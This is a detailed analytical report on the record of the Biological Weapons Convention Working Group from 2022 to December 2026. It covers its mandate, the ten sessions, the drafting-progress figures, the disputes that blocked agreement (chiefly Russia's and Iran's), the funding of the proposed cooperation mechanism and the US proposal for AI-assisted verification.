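# The record of the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group: assessments and criticisms

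## What the Working Group was asked to do and what it has delivered

The Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention is a negotiating body open to every country that belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The treaty's members created it in December 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, and gave it 60 working days over four years. When its tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, the group had adopted no recommendations, although delegations had provisionally accepted most of a long draft report. Outside analysts and some of the diplomats involved disagree about this record. Some see a clear advance on the earlier talks. Others blame a few governments, or the habit of deciding only by consensus, for holding up an agreement that most members wanted. Some also complain that the treaty has gone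 without organised scientific advice for too long.

### The treaty and its institutions

The BWC bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans their use. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It now has 189 states parties (countries that have joined it), and four more countries have signed but not ratified it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

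The Convention allows a state to hold a pathogen or a piece of equipment if the purpose is a permitted one and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Richard Guthrie, whose reports from BWC meetings go back to 2006, explains this "general purpose criterion" in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The criterion has the advantage of covering pathogens nobody has discovered yet, but it also means that counting materials cannot settle whether a state is complying. Littlewood and Lentzos make this point in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) against proposals to verify compliance that way.

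The BWC has no formal system for verifying that states parties comply with it, and no organisation of its own. The chemical weapons treaty has both. Its organisation in The Hague carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and has a standing Scientific Advisory Board. The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit inside UNODA. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, put the treaty's annual budget at $1.8 million and the unit's staff at three, rising to four from 2023. Voluntary contributions paid for another ten staff on fixed terms in 2024. Almost two-thirds of the states parties paid less than $1,000 each towards the treaty in 2021. For transparency, states parties rely on confidence-building measures, which are annual forms reporting their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. Only about half of them submit the forms.

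The Review Conference, which meets about every five years, makes the main decisions. Its final document normally has a part on the conference's own organisation, an article-by-article declaration on the treaty, and decisions on what meetings to hold in the years ahead, on what subjects, and with how much money and staff. Any new body under the treaty, or any new round of negotiations, would ordinarily start at a Review Conference.

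The proper powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, held between Review Conferences, are in dispute. Since 2022 the meeting has done little more than take the formal decisions needed to convene the following year's meetings. Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that Russia objects to the terms on which observers might take part, so the meeting cannot adopt its rules of procedure, and without rules it cannot discuss anything of substance. In 2024 no regional group was able to nominate a chair, so the meeting could not find one in the normal way.

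### The collapse of 2001 and the compromise of 2022

States parties have tried before to give the treaty a verification system. In 1994 a Special Conference, a meeting of the members outside the five-year cycle, set up the Ad Hoc Group, which worked on a legally binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Because the group worked by consensus, this stopped the negotiations, although a number of delegates wanted to continue. From 2003 the members held yearly meetings under a series of programmes, known as the intersessional process, which did not cover verification.

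When the members created the Working Group in 2022, they specified that it does not "supersede, supplant or change" the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The old mandate therefore remains available to the states, chiefly China, Iran and Russia, that Littlewood and Lentzos describe as still holding to the 1990s approach of negotiating a single, legally binding instrument by consensus.

The Ninth Review Conference, which created the Working Group, met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Russia was at war in Ukraine and was accusing the United States of involvement with biological weapons laboratories there, which the United States and Ukraine both denied. But Mackby and Katakam also record a shift in the American position. In late 2021 the United States had proposed a process to examine compliance, which could lead to talks on verification, and it now accepted a body for international cooperation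 that it had earlier opposed.

Many developing countries would accept a deal only if it included cooperation. Article X of the treaty commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, have long complained that they do not get this, and Iran and Cuba, among others, blame sanctions. Countries in every regional group supported creating a scientific advisory body, but Iran had long opposed it.

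A draft final document dated 15 December 2022, the day before the conference ended, would have created the Working Group, a cooperation body and a science body at once, and it described how each would operate. Much of this was gone by the next day. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, announced that there was no consensus on the article-by-article declaration. Russian language about the laboratories was one of the obstacles. The final document also omitted proposals on laboratory biosecurity and better reporting, and any mention of COVID-19. Instead of creating the cooperation and science bodies, the conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" each of them, and left the details to the Working Group.

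The group therefore started with a task that the previous day's draft had treated as done. Delegates still applauded the result. Algeria's representative, Lazhar Soualem, called it "an important step forward" despite higher hopes.

### The mandate

The full text of the 2022 decision appears in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group is to work out "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", which it then recommends to the members. It has seven topics:

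- international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation, which means the laws and regulations that each member needs at home;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, the article on helping a state that a breach of the treaty has put in danger;
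- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The group was also asked to make "appropriate recommendations" so that the members can establish the two bodies left over from the December draft. The cooperation mechanism would support projects under Article X. The science mechanism would review scientific and technological developments and advise the members on them.

According to Guthrie, the Review Conference chose the vague phrase "possible legally-binding measures" to avoid prejudging later talks. Some states hold that verification without legal force is worthless, and others want a mix of binding and non-binding measures.

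The group works by consensus, so it can adopt something only if no state party objects. The conference gave it 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025". At the end, it is to adopt a report for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 or an earlier Special Conference. The group can only make recommendations, so even if it succeeds completely, the same states must then decide on them a second time.

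The Working Group hoped to finish in 2025 but broke no rule by missing that date. Its *Procedural report of the first session of the Working Group* (2023) contains a schedule under which it would write its report by the end of 2025 if members agreed to do so by consensus, and otherwise at the last session of 2026. By Littlewood and Lentzos's tally, the same schedule gave ten of the 60 days to compliance and verification, eight each to cooperation and science, and only two to each of the two mechanisms.

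### Ten sessions

The first session dealt with organisation and did not count towards the 60 days. The other nine account for all of them.

| Session | Dates | Main business | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–16 March 2023 | Officers, rules, schedule | Procedural report |
| 2 | 7–18 August 2023 | Cooperation, science, national implementation | No recommendations |
| 3 | 4–8 December 2023 | Transparency, verification, institutions | No recommendations |
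| 4 | 19–23 August 2024 | Article VII assistance, science, cooperation | Procedural report only |
| 5 | 2–13 December 2024 | Chair's plan to set up both mechanisms early | No report at all |
| 6 | 11–22 August 2025 | Five topics, with a first collated text | No recommendations |
| 7 | 8–12 December 2025 | Draft final report | Procedural report only; 2025 target missed |
| 8 | 9–13 February 2026 | Draft final report | Procedural report only |
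| 9 | 17–21 August 2026 | Draft final report | Procedural report only |
| 10 | 7–11 December 2026 | Draft final report, last chance to adopt it | Under way on 7 December |

A procedural report records only that a session took place, who chaired it, who attended and what papers they submitted. States that disagree on substance can usually agree on such a report, but at the fifth session they did not. The Chair wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to establish the two mechanisms ahead of the rest of the package, one state party objected, and the session closed without a report of any kind. UNODA does not name the objector in its account, but Guthrie identifies it as Russia in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

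For its first two years, the group mostly discussed its topics one at a time. International organisations gave briefings, and selected delegates, the "Friends of the Chair", looked for common ground on each topic. The chair, Ambassador Flávio Damico of Brazil, left for another post in 2024, and Ambassador Frederico Meyer, also of Brazil, replaced him that August.

The Working Group began drafting from a common text late. Meyer circulated a paper of possible elements in May 2025 and a "rolling text" of draft measures on 28 July, two weeks before the sixth session. The rolling text left out the two mechanisms, which Meyer was handling separately. A draft of the whole final report, dated 1 October 2025, gave delegations about ten weeks to review it before the seventh session, which was meant to adopt it. When that session closed on the evening of 12 December, delegations were starting on page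 21 of a 29-page version.

In response to that failure, the members moved a week of meetings from August to February 2026 to hold the eighth session. By the end of the ninth session, the group had used 55 of its 60 days.

### What is adopted and what is still draft

The Working Group has formally adopted only an agenda, rules of procedure, a schedule and its procedural reports, and it has elected officers. None of these changes how the treaty operates.

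Everything else is in the draft report, which has three annexes. Annex I contains the measures on the seven topics, Annex II the cooperation mechanism, and Annex III the science mechanism. In the October 2025 version, Annex I included an international network of laboratories, a network for teaching about biological security, training for states that struggle with their annual forms, and a review of the forms themselves. Much of it was weakly worded. On science, for example, members "are encouraged" to develop voluntary codes of conduct and to share their reflections. On verification, the draft would lead to more talks, but not to inspections or a decision to negotiate them. Guthrie found clear agreement by February 2026 that the Tenth Review Conference should set up an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, but no agreement on which articles of the treaty verification should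 cover.

The draft could also be misread because its closing section states, in the past tense, that the group "made recommendations" on both mechanisms, with blanks for the number of sessions and the date of agreement. These sentences are placeholders, as the group had not made the recommendations.

Since the end of 2025, green in the draft has marked text that delegations have agreed in formal session, and yellow has marked text they have agreed only in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the two together covered 93.5 per cent of the document after that session. But green text is agreed *ad referendum*, which means that states accept it on the assumption that the whole document will be agreed, and no state has to stand by it if the document fails. The matters still open in August included the place of consensus in the new bodies and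 the role of the annual Meeting of States Parties. Meyer had set both aside so that work on other points could continue.

Meyer told delegates at the ninth session that they might have to word some decisions so that the 2027 Review Conference could put them into effect at once. A decision that only started another process might have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032.

This report covers the record up to 7 December 2026, when the tenth session had just opened and had produced no result. In a video address quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. The session runs until 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties, which is to set the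 dates of the Review Conference, follows from 14 to 16 December.

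## The case that it improved on the meetings held before 2022

People who praise the Working Group mostly compare it with the intersessional process, the yearly meetings that the treaty's members held from 2003. The group has had a wider mandate and more time than those meetings, and its delegations have a common text to negotiate. The case that it has achieved more is weaker, because nothing in that text is in force yet.

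### How the intersessional process worked

The Fifth Review Conference met in 2001, after the protocol talks had stopped, and its members suspended it without reaching a conclusion. When they reconvened the next year, they agreed on a modest programme of two meetings a year. A Meeting of Experts discussed the chosen topics around mid-year, and a Meeting of States Parties followed at year's end. Later Review Conferences renewed the arrangement with variations. Guthrie gives this history in *The BWC Working Group* (2023), a set of reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of non-governmental groups.

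Before 2022, members had to choose the topics for the expert meetings by consensus at each Review Conference. Any government could therefore keep a subject off the list, and some resisted verification. The experts held discussions but made no decisions. Participants often praised their meetings for being less formal than ordinary diplomacy, which helped specialists work together. But at the annual meetings that followed, members could not agree on conclusions about the experts' discussions.

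The last round of meetings before 2022 ran from 2018 to 2021. The 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on a programme and left that to the 2017 annual meeting, as Guthrie recalls in CBW Events. That meeting arranged five separate expert meetings a year. The pandemic delayed the final set until 30 August to 8 September 2021. The experts spent two days each on cooperation, on science and technology, and on assistance to states under attack, and one day each on national laws and on "institutional strengthening" of the treaty.

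Members argued about verification on the last of these days, under that broad heading. This was the most heated of the five meetings, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Many non-aligned states repeated a decades-old call for talks on a binding protocol. The United States said it would oppose any such call that ignored the problems behind the failure of 2001. Britain proposed that the annual meeting take some of the decisions reserved for the Review Conference; members disagreed about this too, and still did in August 2026.

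At the annual meeting in November 2021, 56 states made statements. The members welcomed the experts' discussions but could not agree on how to reflect them in the report. It was the third annual meeting in a row to end without a substantive outcome document.

### What supporters say has changed

The 2022 mandate lists compliance and verification as a separate topic. Writing in BWPP's reports in March 2023, Guthrie called this a "step change" but noted that governments differed widely on what "compliance" and "verification" meant. The group also has 15 meeting days a year, compared with eight for the expert meetings of 2021, and its mandate requires it to make recommendations.

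The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was also hopeful, but more guarded. Its *What's Next?* (2023) noted that members had largely marginalised verification since 2001 and that the new group could advance the treaty significantly. It warned, however, that the group might repeat the "consensus-by-deferral" of the earlier meetings, in which members agreed by postponing whatever they disputed.

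The American position had also changed. At the group's first session, Ambassador Ken Ward said that the group should identify building blocks for a later formal negotiation, to "finally achieve an implementation agreement for the BWC". Guthrie observed in BWPP's account that, for much of the previous two decades, the United States would not have expressed that view at a BWC meeting.

Littlewood and Lentzos concluded in December 2024 that the group had made progress, partly because states from different blocs were now writing proposals together. Regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement had often hindered consensus. Denmark, Malawi, Montenegro, Norway, Panama, Singapore and Uruguay jointly set out what a discussion of verification should consider. Georgia, Malawi, Norway and the Philippines identified five elements of a cooperation mechanism that had broad support. France and India proposed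 a way to set up a database of help for states under attack.

Littlewood and Lentzos also drew attention to a November 2024 paper by the United States and six co-sponsors, which they considered more concrete than anything else states had proposed in over two decades. It described a possible BWC implementation organisation whose staff might give members technical help and make familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. But the co-sponsors (Australia, Bulgaria, Germany, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom) were all American allies, so the paper is poor evidence that the old blocs were breaking up. American support for binding measures has also looked less certain since then. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification.

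*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, CBW Events, 2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, speaking on 21 August 2026, his last working day in Geneva. Bencini said that the conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock" by putting verification back on the agenda, and that there had been "huge progress" since. He considered the two mechanisms most important, as a first step towards the institutional framework that the treaty lacks.

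According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Bencini added that no other conference of this kind, including those of other treaties, had ended in consensus. Krasny (2024) writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the BWC result offered a "glimmer of hope" because members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 and of the chemical weapons treaty in 2023 failed to agree on final documents.

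Bencini ran the conference, so he has an obvious interest in its reputation. But he also told delegates that the whole process might implode without an agreement in December. If it did, he said, members would not repeat the exercise, and so would be back where they stood in 2021, before the mandate existed.

### What the drafting figures measure

The share of the draft report that delegations have accepted has risen at every session since December 2025. Meyer and the treaty's support unit have given several figures, which do not all measure the same thing. Guthrie recorded most of them, including those in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

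| Date | Share of the text | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green only | CBW Events |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% | Green and yellow | CBW Events |
| 11 February 2026 | About 70% | Green only | CBW Events |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% | Green and yellow | CBW Events |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% | Green only | CBW Events |
| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% | Green and yellow | CBW Events |
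| 21 August 2026 | 98.2% | Green, yellow and bracketed text | United Nations |

The December figure leaves out yellow text, so the rise from half to 60 per cent partly reflects a change in what Meyer counted. The document also grew from 29 pages to 33 during the December session. The 98.2 per cent figure is the least useful, because square brackets mark proposals that delegations have not agreed.

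Even a consistent series would not measure how close members are to a deal, because a percentage counts every word equally. On 21 August delegations turned two paragraphs green after agreeing to leave the words "by consensus" in brackets for separate talks. Those two words barely affect the percentage, but they concern whether a single government can block a decision. The same afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, delegations could not agree whether an advisory group on cooperation "may", "should" or "will" produce a report.

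Delegations can also agree on a paragraph by leaving out the difficult part. In February they accepted one on enlarging the support unit, with blanks for the staff numbers, as CBW Events reported. In August they accepted one on restricting transfers of materials and technology after its drafters rewrote it to refer back to what earlier Review Conferences had said. Both paragraphs count as agreed text, although members have not yet decided how many staff to pay for and remain divided over transfers.

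Acceptance is not final either. When Meyer opened the ninth session by asking delegations to confirm the yellow text, someone objected to the first paragraph, and delegations then held back several others. He asked them why they had accepted wording in informal talks that they would not accept in plenary. Green text also remains conditional on the whole document. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation declined to approve another paragraph on 21 August because it would need to consider everything "in its totality".

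Progress slowed as the easier text ran out. Between 18 and 21 August the share of text accepted rose by less than three percentage points, even though the later figure includes yellow text and the earlier one does not. By then Meyer had added economic sanctions to the subjects he was setting aside. He compared the position to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. Guthrie notes in CBW Events that negotiators often settle many issues just before a deadline, but that talks have also failed because too much was left for the final days.

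The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, reached a similar view of the August session in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It found measurable progress in the small groups, especially on the science mechanism, but deep disagreement over transfers, and it questioned whether the progress was enough to finish on schedule.

The figures are better evidence of a change in method. The chairs of the 2021 expert meetings wrote summaries that recorded broad agreement or disagreement on each topic. The Working Group's delegations have gone through one document paragraph by paragraph, and a government can see from its markings exactly which words others will not accept.

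### The loss of the annual meetings

In one respect, members now do less together than before 2022. The Review Conference gave the annual Meeting of States Parties three days to manage the budget, follow efforts to recruit new members and consider the support unit's yearly report. A dispute over observers has kept the meeting from doing this work since.

In December 2025, 119 delegations attended the Meeting of States Parties, and members submitted 44 working papers. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), members adopted an agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They set the dates for 2026 and closed the meeting on the first of its three days. The annual meetings before 2022 also reached no substantive conclusions, but in 2021 members at least held a general debate.

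The Working Group did not cause the annual meetings to lapse, and its delegates used the spare days in December 2025 to continue work on the draft report. But the intersessional process consisted of both expert meetings and annual meetings, so a fair comparison has to weigh the Working Group's gains against that lapse.

### Whether the cooperation mechanism would bring new money

The cooperation mechanism is one of the two bodies that Bencini singled out. Littlewood and Lentzos describe how it would have worked under proposals from 2024. A state would request help with a project and set out its aims, timetable and costs. A steering group of up to 21 states would oversee the programme. A voluntary trust fund would pay for the projects, with most recipients contributing 15 per cent.

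Guthrie wrote in CBW Events in December 2025 that the mechanism will be a "paper exercise" if donors only use it to fund projects they would have supported anyway. In Guthrie's view, few delegates had asked how to attract additional money, and many amendments came from people who had clearly never worked on a development project. Guthrie suggested bringing in people who run such projects.

Since 2016, more than 20 states have funded over 311 projects, worth more than $1.6 billion, through the Global Partnership, a programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These donors could move some of that money to a BWC fund without increasing their total funding.

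Delegations have argued about whether contributions should be voluntary or compulsory. CBW Events reported that in August 2025 supporters of compulsory contributions said these would give every member a stake in the mechanism. Opponents replied that developing countries would be paying towards their own assistance. A drawback of voluntary funding is that it can change from year to year. India later pointed out that the idea had begun as a fund with compulsory contributions, and that members had moved to voluntary ones to seek consensus.

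By 2026 delegations were at least negotiating over how to attract donors. In February they discussed letting large donors observe the steering group. Some thought this would give funders too much influence, while others feared that donors would hold back without it. In August the United States objected to accepting money from sources other than states parties. Every other delegation that spoke on the point wanted a wider pool of donors. According to CBW Events, the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. The session ended without agreement on the fund.

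### Costs and the "talking phase"

The new bodies would also need money for staff and meetings. The treaty's budget was $1.1 million in 2017 (BWPP 2017) and $1.8 million in 2023 (Mackby and Katakam). In CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), Guthrie cites estimates that the first measures to strengthen the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget. Based on the 2023 figure, that would be about $3.6 million to $5.4 million a year.

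CBW Events reported that when delegates presented cost estimates for the two mechanisms in 2024, they stressed that the figures were provisional and left out additional posts in the support unit. The sums are small for most governments, but many apply a "zero-growth" rule to international bodies. Guthrie therefore urged delegations to warn their finance ministries early. Littlewood and Lentzos wrote that if some members could not accept any increase, "work may as well end now".

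Guthrie offers people impatient for results a longer timetable, in which the four years since 2023 are a "talking phase". The 2027 Review Conference would start a first phase of action, with the two mechanisms and a new working group on compliance and verification that would meet for 20 days a year. The Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, would consider the results and could begin a second phase that might include substantive negotiations.

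This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the group has changed nothing yet, since its mandate was only to recommend. It is less reassuring about verification, because members would follow four years of talks with up to 80 more days of talks, and any negotiation would begin more than 30 years after the last one stopped. That is close to the deferral UNIDIR warned about in 2023, but the two mechanisms would be operating in the meantime if members agree to create and fund them.

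The timetable also depends on whether members are willing to continue. After the August session, Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that if the group failed, many states would not want to spend four more years on a process that might produce nothing. Some individual delegates had already begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol was an obvious candidate. It has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation body.

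## Why agreement was blocked, and whether the consensus rule is at fault

The Working Group came closest to a concrete result in December 2024, when its chair tried to move the cooperation and science mechanisms ahead of everything else. Both had broad support, according to *Biological weapons and security threats*, a yearbook summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia stopped the plan on the second-to-last evening of the session. Some analysts conclude that a few governments are obstructing the rest, while others blame the consensus rule for allowing it.

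### The night of 12 December 2024

At the end of the fifth session's first week, Meyer proposed that members set up both mechanisms with provisional mandates. A Special Conference in 2025 would adopt them, and the work on them would inform the harder talks on compliance and verification.

Delegations received the last full version of the proposal on Wednesday 11 December. On Thursday they negotiated in a small group, saw three replacement paragraphs in the afternoon, and continued behind closed doors, expecting to work late. In CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), Guthrie describes the mood as typical of the last days of a BWC meeting, with some progress towards consensus and no certainty of reaching it. The talks stopped after Russia raised a point about the 2022 mandate.

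Under paragraph 16, the group adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work", and the Tenth Review Conference or an earlier Special Conference then considers it. Russia held that this paragraph also applied to the two mechanisms, which paragraphs 18 and 19 cover. Meyer understood this to mean that the group had to finish every item on its agenda before members could establish either mechanism.

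The wording partly supports this reading, since paragraph 16 mentions only one report, at the end. But the 2022 document puts the decisions on the mechanisms under separate headings. Bencini, who had presided over the conference that agreed the text, told delegates the next day that he disagreed with Russia's interpretation. Others asked why Russia had not raised it earlier.

Meyer's speech that Friday was the most furious Guthrie had seen in international diplomacy, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), which prints it in full. Meyer said that if the mechanisms had to wait, they would "at best" be "born old", and developing countries would suffer most. He ended by apologizing for having believed that the devil was only in the details: "I now see that it found its way in this very room."

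Nearly 40 statements followed, many of them regretful. Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its formal documents) would convene a Special Conference if a majority of members asked for one. France had prepared a declaration for states to sign. By custom, delegates in plenary do not name a state that objected in private talks, so Belgium invited the objector to repeat its objection openly, but no state did. Meyer closed the session after the last speaker on his list, without trying to adopt a report. Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate before he did so.

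A month later, the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, wrote in *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025) that a single state had "unilaterally undermined the noteworthy progress achieved throughout 2024". It recommended strengthening the treaty step by step, adding capabilities as members agreed on them.

This is a fair description of the evening, but the plan might have failed even without Russia's intervention. Iran wanted members to agree on all the group's measures at the same time, which would also have delayed the mechanisms. In *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (CBW Events, 2024), Guthrie compared this to assembling a whole car before testing the engine. None of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its intervention. No Special Conference followed. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that the August 2025 session was probably the last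 chance to call one, since a conference called later would have been too close to the 2027 Review Conference to offer much advantage.

### The laboratory allegations

Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine have taken up much of the treaty's business since 2022, but they began before the invasion. Lentzos and Francese (2023), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, trace the quarrel to 2020, when the United States put export restrictions on three Russian defence ministry facilities that it linked to a biological weapons programme. In April 2021 the US State Department formally assessed that Russia had an offensive programme. That October the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers expressed concern about more than 200 American laboratories abroad.

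After the invasion, Russia took its claims to the UN Security Council, where UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the organisation knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Russia then called a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the treaty, only the second in its history. Besides Russia, Ukraine and the United States, 89 states took part and 42 of them made statements, but the meeting reached no agreed conclusion.

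Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation under Article VI, which no state had done before. On 2 November 2022, Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Lentzos interprets the abstentions as a protest against Russia's diplomacy rather than indecision.

Russia submitted the allegations again at the Working Group's sessions in August and December 2023. The United States replied that Russia had never intended a real consultation. It said that on the first day of the 2022 meeting, before the United States and Ukraine had given their presentation, Russia was circulating a draft statement that they had failed to answer its questions. Both countries consider the matter closed.

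Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, told the annual meeting on 16 December 2024 that the issue remained open. *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2024) calls it a "significant irritant" that hinders work under the treaty. The statement does not mention paragraph 16, although Russia had halted the talks over that paragraph four days earlier.

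### The dispute over observers

Russia's objections to observers have done more lasting damage to the annual meetings. In December 2023 it questioned whether the European Union could submit working papers to the Working Group. A few days later, at the Meeting of States Parties, it asked the chair to remove the informal session where non-governmental organisations speak. Nearly 40 delegations disagreed, noting that the practice dated from 1996.

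Russia then said that it would accept the rules of procedure only if members applied them exactly as written. The rule on observers lets regional organisations and non-governmental groups attend but does not mention speeches, so Russia concluded that these observers could not speak. No other delegation that spoke agreed with this reading, but the meeting could not hold its debate without consensus on the rules.

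Lentzos sees Russia's objections partly as retaliation for a harsh NATO statement at the 2022 Review Conference, and the non-governmental groups as unintended victims. But Russia has raised similar objections in other disarmament bodies in Geneva, so the NATO statement cannot be the whole explanation.

CBW Events calculated that the 2024 annual meeting used about 25 of its 1,080 available minutes. Members had already paid for the room and interpreters. In 2025 the chair suspended the meeting for consultations that were meant to take 20 minutes but took 90, and they produced only an agreement to deal with procedure. South Africa, speaking for the African members, warned that this could reduce confidence in the treaty. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

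The dispute also arose over the draft report in February 2026. When delegations discussed whether large donors could observe the cooperation mechanism's steering group, Russia repeated its objection to observers addressing meetings.

### What Russia and Iran say they want

Russia's own case is that other states have kept the treaty weak. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) wants members to resume work on a binding protocol that covers every article and includes verification. It complains that the United States has blocked this since 2001. Vorontsov added that earlier expert groups had found verification measures useful, and that most members agreed with Russia. He listed several Russian proposals for the Working Group:

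- mobile medical units to help after an attack or in an epidemic;
- a procedure for investigating alleged breaches;
- a scientific advisory committee;
- annual reporting of military biological work done abroad.

China, Russia and Iran blame the United States for the failure to reach agreement in 2001. In their 2021 statement, the Chinese and Russian ministers said that members had almost reached consensus when the United States withdrew. Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, told the 2025 annual meeting that the United States had obstructed an instrument that was "indispensable" to accountability.

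The American rejection is documented, but it does not explain why Russia, which wants a scientific committee, stopped a plan that would have created a science body in 2025. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events in August 2025 that some delegations had refused earlier proposals because verification was not on the agenda, and that it would be odd for them to block progress now that it had been added.

Iran's demands are easier to identify. The main one, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini* (Bahreini, 2025), is that a cooperation mechanism must be able to deal with sanctions, which Iran considers incompatible with Article X. Bahreini also asked for a "balanced" report covering all aspects of the treaty. Guthrie has repeatedly contrasted Iran, which takes positions on substance, with Russia, which seems to use procedure to prevent discussion of substance. If that is right, members can at least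 offer Iran something in exchange for its agreement.

Iran can still be obstructive. It used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences, according to CBW Events. In December 2025 it repeatedly tried to amend the draft report to reflect positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

### How much the war explains

Governments blocked agreement long before Russia invaded Ukraine. Think Global Health (2022), an online publication on health policy, lists several cases besides the American rejection of 2001. In 2011 Spain, Greece and Portugal withdrew their promised backing for a larger support unit, and China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia blocked even modest improvements. In 2016 last-minute Iranian objections kept the Review Conference from making any substantive decisions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) noted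 that the lack of an agreed programme of meetings put members' continuing work at risk.

The war made matters worse. Shortly before the Review Conference, Think Global Health judged that prospects in early 2022 had been the best in years, because the Chinese, Russian and American plans had enough in common for a compromise. It now predicted that Russia would fail to win support for its laboratory allegations and would retaliate by blocking consensus at the conference, which would prevent members from strengthening the treaty.

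Members approved a final document and created the Working Group, so that forecast was wrong about the outcome, though it was right about the source of the trouble. Russia wanted the article-by-article declaration to call for a consensual solution to its allegations. The United States and Ukraine would accept only a note that the consultative meeting and the Security Council vote had taken place. Lentzos and Francese recount that this deadlock led the conference to delete the whole section. Francese was a member of the Italian team that ran the conference and helped negotiate the new programme.

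Two weeks before the conference opened, The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* had predicted more cautiously that agreeing on language for Articles V and VI might be difficult and could contribute to failure. Members could not agree on the language, but the conference avoided failure by dropping it. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie called the result a mixture of "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral", since members removed some disputes from the text and left others to the Working Group.

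The war in Ukraine is a good explanation for how intense the laboratory dispute became and for some of the trouble over observers. It is a weaker explanation for Iran's conduct, which was much the same in 2016. States also reached agreement in 2022, when the war had been going on for almost ten months.

### The American position since 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had been reluctant about verification for more than 20 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

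Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that delegates should treat the speech as a political opening rather than dwell on its technical weaknesses. No expert thought that AI alone could solve the verification problem, since the same equipment can make medicines or weapons. But members could suggest other uses for American AI tools to the United States, such as helping poorer countries with their annual forms. Fluegel warned in early December that the opportunity was fading because nothing had followed the speech.

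The United States followed up on the initiative, though without much detail. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it encouraged other countries to join, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could improve the annual forms, flag worrying research and help screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification near the end, without connecting it to AI.

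The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was unimpressed. The United States had submitted no working paper on the proposal to the Working Group, and Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. CBW Events was more positive, taking DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level attention. The Trench article's author could recall only three other visits at that rank in 29 years of BWC meetings.

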